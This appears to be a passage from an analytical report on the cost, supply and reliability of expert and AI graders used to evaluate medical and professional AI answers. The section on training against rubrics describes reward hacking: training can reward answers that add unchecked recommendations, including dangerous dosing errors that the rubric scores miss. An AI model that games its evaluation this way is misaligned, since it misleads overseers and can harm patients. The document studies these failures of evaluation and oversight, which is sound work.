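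| Work | Hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist physicians | $130–150 | Mercor, recruiting |
| Generalist physicians | $115–150 | Mercor, recruiting |
| International physicians | $60–180 | Mercor, recruiting |
| Medicine and nursing, December 2026 | Median $37 at Invisible, $180 at Handshake AI | AITraining.jobs, a job board |
| Physicians doing AI work | Median $190, range $100–420 | Mozibox, 19 workers' reports |
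| Condensed matter physicists, October 2026 | $170 | PYMNTS, from recruiters' advertisements |
| Mathematics and science, US-open roles, December 2026 | Median $90 | AITraining.jobs, a job board |
| Mineral exploration geophysicist, December 2026 | $80–90 | AITraining.jobs, from a Mercor listing |

Recruiters want applicants, so they have a reason to advertise the top of a range. The 19 physicians had no such reason, but people pleased with their pay may be more likely to report it. Part of the gap between $37 and $180 probably comes from platforms hiring in different countries and counting nurses together with physicians.

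The highest reported rates are a poor basis for a budget. Surge's chief executive told Fast Company Middle East that some of its experts earn up to $500 an hour, and a 2026 Advisor Perspectives article is headlined *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* Mercor's average is much lower, at $91 an hour according to its home page.

### Five million experts, or thirty thousand

Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company has more than five million experts in its network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". He was announcing a $750 million funding round that valued Mercor at $20 billion, and a large network makes the company look harder to copy.

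Mercor's five million people are probably those who have signed up, because its other figures imply a far smaller active workforce. The company reports paying out more than $4 million a day. At $91 an hour, that buys about 44,000 hours of work a day, or 308,000 a week, which is less than four minutes each for five million people. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) profiles a pediatrician who works ten hours a week. If that is typical, about 31,000 people work in a given week. Bloomberg Law reports tens of thousands of people on part-time contracts, and *Mercor*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, reports more than 30,000 active each week.

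Signing up doesn't prove expertise either. Sacra cites Forbes reports of manipulated bonus payments and suspected North Korean contractors in Mercor's network. Mercor says it recovered the fraudulent payments and that customers lost no money.

AI developers' spending on human data is known mostly from the firms that receive it. The chief executive of Handshake, which sells human data, told Perrigo that each leading AI company spent around $1 billion a year on it in mid-2025 and that these budgets were growing. Sacra's *Surge AI* estimates that Surge reached $1.2 billion in annualized revenue in 2024, mainly from about a dozen AI developers, with around 50,000 expert contractors. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* (Riley, 2026) reports that Foody put Mercor's annualized revenue above $2 billion in June 2026.

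That last figure is at least consistent with Mercor's payouts to contractors of $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. Sacra estimates that contractors receive 60–70% of what customers pay, which implies revenue of $2.1–2.4 billion. So developers are spending billions on expert work, though nobody outside the companies knows how much of that pays for grading.

### The cost of a set of verdicts

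Graders' pay can be worked out from four numbers:

cost = items × graders per item × (minutes per verdict / 60) × hourly pay

HealthBench's physicians gave 60,896 verdicts, a total that counts each physician's verdict on an item separately. If each verdict took five minutes, including reading the conversation, the pay would come to about $710,000 at $140 an hour, the middle of Mercor's range for specialists. The five minutes is an assumption, and a physician who judges several criteria on one answer would be faster.

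| Minutes per verdict | Hourly pay | Hours | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $140 | 2,030 | $284,000 |
| 5 | $140 | 5,075 | $710,000 |
| 5 | $180 | 5,075 | $913,000 |
| 15 | $140 | 15,224 | $2.1 million |

If the recruiting firm keeps 30–40% of the price, the developer would pay $1.0–1.2 million for the grading in the $710,000 row. The formula also excludes the cost of writing the rubric and of vetting and training the graders.

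Longer tasks cost much more to grade. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations. Specialists compared work such as reports and spreadsheets from a model and a human professional, without being told which was which. Graders took an average of 109 minutes on a task they hadn't seen before, more than a quarter of the 404 minutes a professional took to do it.

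For each model, the researchers collected three attempts at each of 220 tasks and had three people grade each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons, or about 3,600 hours at 109 minutes each. They priced a review at $86, which gives about $170,000 per model and $1.2 million for the seven models they tested. The estimate of hours is probably too high, because a grader who has already studied a task needs less time for the next comparison and could rank several models' work in one sitting.

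The $86 estimate is probably too low because it is based on median US wages, about $47 an hour, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that experienced professionals would cost more. At Mercor's average of $91 an hour, 109 minutes would cost $165, and grading seven models would cost $2.3 million. Repeating this for every new version of a model would soon become a burden for a developer, and a university group might not be able to afford it even once.

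### How disagreement adds to the bill

Even after spending that long, GDPval's graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. When other specialists re-examined tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they rated GPT-5's work better about 23% of the time. A developer who wants a reliable grade for each answer therefore has to pay several graders.

The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in educational testing, gives the number. Let R be one grader's reliability, such as an intraclass correlation, and 1 − R the share of the variation in scores that is error. Averaging k graders leaves the real differences untouched and divides the error by k, so the reliability of the average is

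R / (R + (1 − R)/k) = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

One of the studies of AI graders in the next section put a single clinician's reliability at 0.43.

| Clinicians per answer | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 0.90 |

It takes six clinicians to reach 0.8, a common target, and twelve to reach 0.9. HealthBench used two physicians for most of its 29,511 cases. Using six for every case would raise the five-minute budget from $710,000 to about $2.1 million.

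Having six clinicians grade each answer makes sense when a developer is writing an answer key or deciding whether a particular answer is dangerous. To compare the average scores of two models, it is better to have one clinician grade each answer and to use more answers. At R = 0.43, the average of 6,000 verdicts on 6,000 different answers has less than a third of the variance of an average of 6,000 verdicts on 1,000 answers. This advice assumes that writing more questions costs little and that no single grader gives too many of the verdicts, since that grader might be unusually harsh.

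The formula also assumes that graders' errors are independent. Clinicians who trained on the same mistaken guideline will make the same mistake, which raises the calculated reliability just as agreement about quality would. If shared mistakes account for 0.10 of the 0.43, six clinicians would still appear to have a reliability of 0.82, but only about 63% of the variation in their average grade would reflect the quality of the answers. Adding more clinicians could raise that to at most 77%.

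Hiring more graders doesn't resolve disagreements between schools of thought. When three psychiatrists graded mental health advice, a single psychiatrist's grades had a reliability of 0.295 on active listening and 0.087 on proper limits. By the formula, reaching 0.8 would take 10 psychiatrists for active listening and 42 for proper limits. But hiring 42 psychiatrists wouldn't settle whether a chatbot must remind users that it is a machine. The average grade would depend on how many psychiatrists from each school the recruiter hired, and another panel with a different mix could produce a different but equally precise average.

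### Where more money finds more graders

At five minutes each, HealthBench's verdicts would have taken about 5,075 hours, an average of 27 hours for each of its 186 physicians. Mercor's listing for specialists specifies at least 20 hours a week for six weeks, and about 42 physicians working that schedule could complete all the verdicts.

Finding 42 internists should be easy. The Association of American Medical Colleges counts about 120,000 active internal medicine physicians in the United States, excluding subspecialists such as cardiologists. If 1% of them graded answers for ten hours a week, they would supply 12,000 hours a week and finish the grading in about three days.

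Medical genetics is a much smaller specialty. The US Government Accountability Office reported about 1,240 certified medical geneticists in the country in 2019. One percent of them, about 12 people, would need about ten months to do the same work.

Higher pay can draw more hours from both groups. Physicians' median pay is at least $239,200 a year, or about $115 an hour full-time, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Mercor's $130–150 an hour is therefore enough to interest many physicians in some evening work, but perhaps not those in the best-paid specialties. If a higher rate persuaded 5% of geneticists to take part instead of 1%, the ten months would fall to about two.

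Higher pay can't quickly produce more geneticists, because a doctor needs years of specialist training after medical school. It doesn't help much when a question concerns a rare disorder that only five people in the country know well, because a developer who paid all five would still have at most five independent opinions. Higher fees might also take experts' time away from patients.

A product manager at Mercor, a recruiting firm, told Fast Company Middle East that the company sometimes looks for "named individuals" because so few people in the world meet a project's standard. The claim also helps Mercor advertise its services. In the same article, the head of Invisible said that clients may expect 50 experts in a field like computational biology overnight. He was illustrating how specialized the work had become, but if his firm can meet such requests, computational biologists are not yet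 in short supply.

Epoch AI's experience with a mathematics test suggests that a single reviewer can limit a project even when it has many contributors. Many mathematicians could contribute at once to *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a collection of unsolved research problems. But Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team, reviewed every problem himself and said this limited the work.

### Are developers simply spending too little?

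Arguably, there is no serious shortage, because grading a test takes a tiny share of specialists' time and costs little for the companies whose models are being graded. Paying six physicians for every HealthBench case would have cost about $2.1 million, or 0.2% of the $1 billion a year that Handshake's chief executive thinks each leading developer spends on human data. Humanity's Last Exam had a prize pool of $500,000. Burnham has suggested thinking of benchmark budgets as a percentage of AI companies' revenue, and a few million dollars is a very small percentage.

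For tests in large specialties, developers could probably afford more graders, more time per answer and a second check of every answer key. One reason they don't pay for these may be that universities and non-profits build many of the best-known tests, while the companies whose models are tested have the money. A company also has less reason to pay for finding errors in a public test than for data that improve its own model.

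Training needs many more verdicts than testing. If a developer wanted ten million verdicts, at five minutes each and $140 an hour, it would pay about $117 million for 833,000 hours of work. Internists could supply those hours if 1.4% of them worked ten hours a week for a year, so cost would limit the developer long before the number of internists did. If every medical geneticist in the United States worked the same schedule, they would supply only about 620,000 hours. Few developers would need ten million verdicts on genetics, but the calculation shows that the number of experts in a field can matter more than their fee.

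More spending also can't settle cases like the biopsy slide that expert pathologists still disagreed about after two meetings. Before doubling its budget, a developer could have the same people grade a small sample twice to find out whether extra graders would help.

### Whether the experts will keep their skills

Demand for a particular kind of expert may not last. Longreads quotes the journalist Josh Dzieza, who points out that each of these jobs lasts only until machines can imitate the skill, while a person needs years to develop it. Recruiters have already raised their standards. Mercor now expects software engineers to know an unusual programming language or to have very high scores in coding contests. If models keep improving, developers will need graders who are better than most of today's, and every field has fewer people at that level.

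AI tools may also weaken the skills of specialists who use them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland that began using an AI system to highlight such growths. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the system arrived, they used it in only some examinations. The researchers compared the examinations done without AI in the three months before its arrival with those done without it in the three months after.

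| Examinations | Patients | Patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

An adenoma is a growth that can turn cancerous. The drop of 6 percentage points in unassisted examinations is statistically significant (95% confidence interval: 1.6 to 10.5 points) and remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the system's help become less attentive without it.

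The study was observational, so something else could have changed at the same time. Critics pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. The last row of the table makes this explanation more plausible, because doctors found adenomas in fewer patients with the system's help than they had before it arrived. Either they had lost more skill than the system made up for, or the patients or the workload had changed. Three months is also a short time for someone who has done 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill, though it may be long enough to lose the habit of looking carefully. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the system, keep their workload equal, and then take the system away from everyone.

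Spotting a growth on live video also differs from judging a written answer, because a grader has time to think and look things up. The Polish result is therefore a reason to measure specialists' unaided performance regularly, rather than a forecast of how well they will grade in ten years. The study included no trainees, who may be at greater risk than experienced doctors because someone who has always worked with AI may never learn to work without it.

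Reliance on AI could also distort estimates of how many graders a developer needs. If six physicians have all come to depend on the same model, they will tend to accept the same wrong answers. Their measured reliability would rise and the developer would seem to need fewer of them, even though their verdicts would be less informative about whether the model was right.

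## AI graders built from a few experts' judgments

Expert grading would cost far less if a few specialists could set the standard once and a language model could then apply it to every answer. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) did roughly this with eight physicians in Japan. They adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine. The physicians checked the rubrics and graded an AI answer to each conversation, work budgeted at about 80 hours and 860,000 yen. An AI grader then applied the rubrics' 1,022 criteria to three answers per conversation from each of 18 models. It gave about 55,000 verdicts, almost as many as HealthBench's 186 physicians.

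### From interviews to a grader

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate method used by Forum AI, a company that builds AI graders. The company first shows AI-written answers to senior practitioners and asks them to explain their judgments in detail, including what would change their minds. It has done several hundred hours of these interviews across different fields. A small in-house group then looks for reasoning that recurs across experts and writes it up as rules, each with a rating scale and a space where raters explain their choice.

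Other experts then use the rules to label a set of AI answers without seeing one another's labels. If they keep disagreeing about a rule, the team rewrites it. A senior expert settles the remaining disputes. When experts hold reasonable but incompatible views, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary.

After that, the rules stay fixed while engineers adjust the AI grader to match the experts' labels. Otherwise the team could increase agreement with the labels by rewriting the rules to suit the grader. A grader for a simple question may be a single request to a language model. Harder questions need a chain of steps, with ordinary code for the steps that require no judgment, such as adding up scores.

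Forum AI has published tests of this method only on AI answers about the news, not on science or medicine. One grader sorts each source an answer cites into one of six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and flags state-controlled outlets. Another decides whether the answer is politically neutral and, if not, which way it leans.

Goldfarb and colleagues don't give the total number of experts. For each test, two experts labelled the items and a senior expert settled their disagreements, so very few people decided the final labels.

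| What they labelled | Test items | Agreement between the two experts (Krippendorff's alpha) | AI grader's match with the final labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 146 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State control of the outlet | 147 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutrality | 159 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Political lean | 99 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that the graders match the experts' consensus about as well as the experts agree with each other. But the last two columns use different measures. Alpha corrects for chance agreement and F1 does not, so the grader's 0.86 on neutrality doesn't mean that it beat the experts' 0.72.

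The engineers did not use the test items to adjust the grader, so it can handle new answers of a familiar kind. Nobody has shown that it can handle subjects its experts did not cover. Goldfarb and colleagues write that a new field needs its own experts and rules, and that another equally qualified panel might have set a different standard.

### What the experts added

Goldfarb and colleagues tested how much the experts contributed by asking two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to build graders of source quality on their own. The agents received a short description of the task and some unlabelled examples, and could revise their work once.

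| Compared with expert consensus | Claude Code with the experts' rules | Claude Code alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of sources (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Spotting problem sources (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking of whole answers (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error in an answer's score | 12.8 points | 28.9 points | 27.6 points |

The gap is large, but some of it probably comes from definitions. The experts counted all commercial and informal content as a problem, and the agents had to guess that rule. A fairer comparison would give an ordinary model only the finished rules. If it did as well as the calibrated grader, the value would lie in the written rules, which are easy to copy. Goldfarb and colleagues plan to test the parts of their method separately. Until then, their claim that clever prompting can't replace expert reasoning goes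 beyond the evidence, since the agents had only one revision.

Even the calibrated grader's ranking of whole answers correlated only weakly with the experts' ranking. A developer would need to rank whole answers accurately to tell a well-sourced one from a badly sourced one.

### Agreeing as well as clinicians do

The best-known medical evidence for AI graders comes from *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025). A jury of three language models scored 56 answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and at least two clinicians also scored each answer. Agreement, measured by intraclass correlation (ICC), was 0.47 between the jury and the clinicians and 0.43 between clinicians. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the jury can stand in for clinicians.

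With only 56 answers, the jury's true figure could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.69. The jury did better than the clinicians on patients' questions (0.63 against 0.52) but worse on clinical notes (0.31 against 0.46). A program that only measures how closely an answer resembles a reference text also scored higher than the clinicians overall, at 0.44, though few people would let it grade medical advice unsupervised.

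Both headline figures describe the average of two raters. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single clinician's reliability is about 0.27, so a developer would need eleven clinicians per answer to reach 0.8. Six would be enough if 0.43 were the reliability of a single clinician.

The comparison also favours the jury, because Bedi and colleagues compared the jury with the clinicians' average but compared clinicians with one another. If each clinician's score is the answer's true quality plus independent error, one clinician's scores would correlate with true quality at √0.27, or 0.52, and the average of two at √0.43, or 0.66. The jury's ICC of 0.47 implies a correlation of about 0.31 with the clinicians' average, and so about 0.31 / 0.66, or 0.47, with true quality. The jury is slightly worse than one clinician on these figures, though the sample is too small to rank them, and neither would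 judge a single answer well.

HealthBench's AI grader, GPT-4.1, has a macro-F1 of 0.709, according to Borgohain and Mariathas, who report that physicians agree with it about as well as they agree with each other. For one kind of verdict, such as "met",

F1 = 2 × (cases where both gave it) / (cases where the grader gave it + cases where the physician gave it)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Suppose a physician marks 77 of 100 criteria as met. A grader that marks all 100 as met agrees with the physician 77% of the time, but its F1 scores are 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is 0.44. A second grader also marks 77 as met, and 67 of those are ones the physician marked as met. Its F1 scores are 0.87 and 0.57, and its macro-F1 is 0.72, which is close to GPT-4.1's. Yet it catches only 13 of the 23 criteria the physician marked as not met.

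Hisada and colleagues report apparently stronger results. On the Japanese cases, nine AI graders had macro-F1 scores of 0.795 to 0.851, while two physicians grading independently scored 0.756 against each other. But the comparison favors the AI graders, because the researchers scored them against verdicts that a review group had already settled. The physicians agreed with each other on 75.6% of items. If each is right with probability p and their errors are independent, then p² + (1 − p)² = 0.756, and p is about 0.86. One physician would therefore match the settled verdicts about as well as the best AI grader did.

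Some developers also set a low bar for accepting an AI grader. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, one way for the grader to pass is if the confidence interval around its macro-F1 includes the physicians' average. Testing the grader on a smaller sample widens the interval, which makes it easier to pass.

A grader that applies a rubric faithfully can also score answers wrongly because the rubric itself is wrong. In one of the Japanese cases, about a user with chest pain, the machine-translated rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers, so none of 54 AI answers got credit for telling the user to call an ambulance. After the physicians changed the number to Japan's 119, 48 of them did. Over a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control were faults in HealthBench's own rubrics, including one that deducted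 eight points for good first-aid advice.

### How many expert verdicts an AI grader can save

A developer can use an imperfect AI grader by measuring its error and correcting for it. Suppose an AI grader passes 80% of 100,000 answers. Experts grade a random 1,000 of them and pass 74%, while the AI grader passes 82% of the same 1,000. The AI grader's pass rate on the sample was 8 points too high, so subtracting 8 points from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 72% for all the answers.

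The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the AI grader's verdicts and the true ones. The AI verdicts account for a share ρ² of the variation in the true verdicts, and the experts' sample has to average out only the rest. With unlimited AI verdicts and the best weighting,

variance of corrected estimate = (1 − ρ²) × variance of the experts' estimate alone

The developer therefore needs (1 − ρ²) times as many expert verdicts for the same precision. At ρ = 0.5 the factor is 0.75, so 750 verdicts give the precision that would otherwise require 1,000. The other rows of the table use published kappas and rank correlations as rough substitutes for ρ.

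| AI grader | ρ | Expert verdicts needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| News grader, whole answers | 0.37 | 860 |
| Worked example | 0.50 | 750 |
| Best grader on the Japanese medical cases | 0.70 | 510 |
| News grader, problem sources | 0.79 | 380 |

These savings apply only to estimates of an average, such as a model's overall score. Training requires a grade for every answer, and correcting the average doesn't fix errors in the individual grades.

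### When the grader is no better than the model

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method can save more than this when experts grade a random sample and each verdict is either "right" or "wrong". They also derived a stricter limit for testing the newest models, which may be better than any available grader. If the grader's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so the developer can save at most half of the expert verdicts, however many AI verdicts it collects.

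For example, a model might answer 100 questions and get 90 right, while a grader misjudges 10 of the answers.

| Where the grader's 10 mistakes fall | Answers it rejects | Rejected answers that are really wrong | Expert verdicts saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on right answers | 20 | 10 | 44% |
| Half on right answers, half on wrong ones | 10 | 5 | 20% |
| All on wrong answers | 0 | 0 | None |

Even in the best case, the grader makes as many mistakes as the model does, so half of the answers it rejects are correct. Experts have to check a sample of the rejected answers to find the actual share.

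Dorner and colleagues checked the theory on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. When graders gave right-or-wrong verdicts, the possible saving was often much less than half, and it reached half only when leading models graded a far weaker one. Letting graders express their confidence as a probability increased the saving, but it remained below half when the grader judged a stronger model.

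Without correction, even an accurate grader can rank models in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues took Claude Sonnet's answers to MMLU and simulated better models by correcting some of its mistakes. When they used GPT-4's answers as the key, the better models ranked lower. A stronger model is more often right where the grader is wrong, and it loses a point each time. In the worst case, a grader that is right 95% of the time can reliably rank only models whose scores differ by more than 10 points.

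The theorem assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, and that the developer picks answers for expert review at random and knows nothing in advance about the grader's errors. Later work relaxes these conditions without overturning the result. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses earlier results to choose which pairs of models people should compare next. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) factors into its estimate how often the grader approves wrong answers and how often it approves correct ones. A developer who already knows those rates needs fewer new expert verdicts, but rates measured on older models may not hold for a new one that makes subtler mistakes. Dorner and colleagues tried sampling separately from groups of similar questions, which rarely saved more than half of the expert verdicts.

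### Errors that grader and model share

In the table of 100 questions, the worst case is when the grader makes all its mistakes on wrong answers. This tends to happen when the grader makes the same factual errors as the model. If both wrongly treat a drug as safe in pregnancy, the model will recommend it and the grader will mark the answer correct.

As models get stronger, AI graders may more often share the mistakes of the models they grade. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors coincide more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. Choosing a grader from another company therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

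Adding more AI graders helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI graders. The usual formula for the number of independent graders that k correlated ones are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

where c is the average correlation. For ten graders this gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, and no number of additional graders with the same correlation could raise it above 4.8. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues made, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis had ignored shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single grader did better than the whole panel, because the weaker ones outvoted it with the same mistakes.

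When several AI graders all disagree with an expert's label, the label may be wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of AI grader made largely the same errors. Possible causes include disagreement among the human raters, an overly literal reading of the rubric, and unwritten conventions. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking AI graders on a small set of trusted examples, which would expose shared mistakes. For medical advice, a trustworthy set would require several physicians per example.

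### Training a model to please the rubric

A rubric written in advance can't list every mistake a model might make. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an answer containing a hundredfold overdose that gets practically the same score as the safe version. They had a language model insert a single error into otherwise unchanged answers to questions from HealthBench and two other medical tests. Doctors, medical students and other clinical reviewers examined 117 of the altered HealthBench answers. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care, but the rubric scores often stayed the same.

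Training would then reward the dangerous answer as much as the safe one. Suppose, with invented figures, that each extra recommendation has a 30% chance of earning two points and a 5% chance of being harmful in a way that no criterion covers. Each one would add 0.6 points on average, so training would encourage the model to add more. An answer with ten extra recommendations would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one harmful one. Farrow and colleagues cite a study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which training on rubric scores made answers more complete but less factually accurate.

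Developers can add a criterion for each known type of error, and Farrow and colleagues found that this improves detection of that type. They also found that checking answers against retrieved medical sources caught some errors the rubrics had missed. Both methods also produced objections to the original answers, and a developer would need clinicians to decide which were justified.

Forum AI keeps its test questions private and plans to replace about a third of them over time, so that AI companies can't tailor their models to the questions. These measures wouldn't protect a developer that trained a model directly against the grader. The developer would need experts to periodically grade new answers from the trained model, to check whether quality was rising along with the score.

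### Giving the grader an advantage

Dorner and colleagues accept that their limit of one half doesn't apply when grading is much easier than answering. The limit rises to three quarters of the expert verdicts if the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, and to 95% if it makes a tenth as many. A grader has this advantage when it compares a diagnosis with the one a hospital confirmed, as in Microsoft's test.

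Reference answers can also help rank AI systems. In Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, 28 systems answered questions from 100 hospital patients. Three medical students judged every answer, and software measured how closely each answer resembled one written by a clinician. The best of these similarity measures put about 78% of pairs of systems in the same order as the students' judgments of whether the systems had answered the question (a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, of 0.56). When the software used sentences from the patient's notes as the reference instead, the correlation vanished or turned negative.

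This is useful for choosing among systems but doesn't show that the software can judge individual answers. The students weren't specialists, and their agreement (kappa) was only 0.35 on whether an answer addressed the question and 0.16 on its use of medical knowledge.

Asking AI graders a narrower question can help as much as giving them a reference. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) used a jury of ten language models that only had to decide whether a clinical summary contained a given fact. The jury's agreement with the majority verdict of seven physicians, measured by kappa, was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician, though the confidence intervals overlap. Checking whether a fact is present requires much less medical judgment than deciding whether the whole summary is good enough.

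Farrow and colleagues found a similar effect with rubrics. When a rubric contained only general criteria, strong graders were much better than weak ones at telling correct answers from false ones. When it listed specific medical facts, the gap narrowed, because the graders relied less on their own knowledge. Removing those facts raised the share of tied scores on the hardest pairs from 3.6% to 39%.

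The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers graders that judge an answer through explicit checking steps instead of reading it once. Such a grader could use tools to get some of the facts without asking a specialist, for example by running a paper's code or looking up a drug's maximum dose.

Soni and Demner-Fushman needed only 100 clinician-written answers, while the students made 8,400 judgments on each aspect of the systems' answers. But a clinician could write those reference answers because the patients' notes contained the relevant evidence. For an untested hypothesis about a new alloy, a specialist could only give an opinion, and the grader would reproduce that opinion, including any mistakes.
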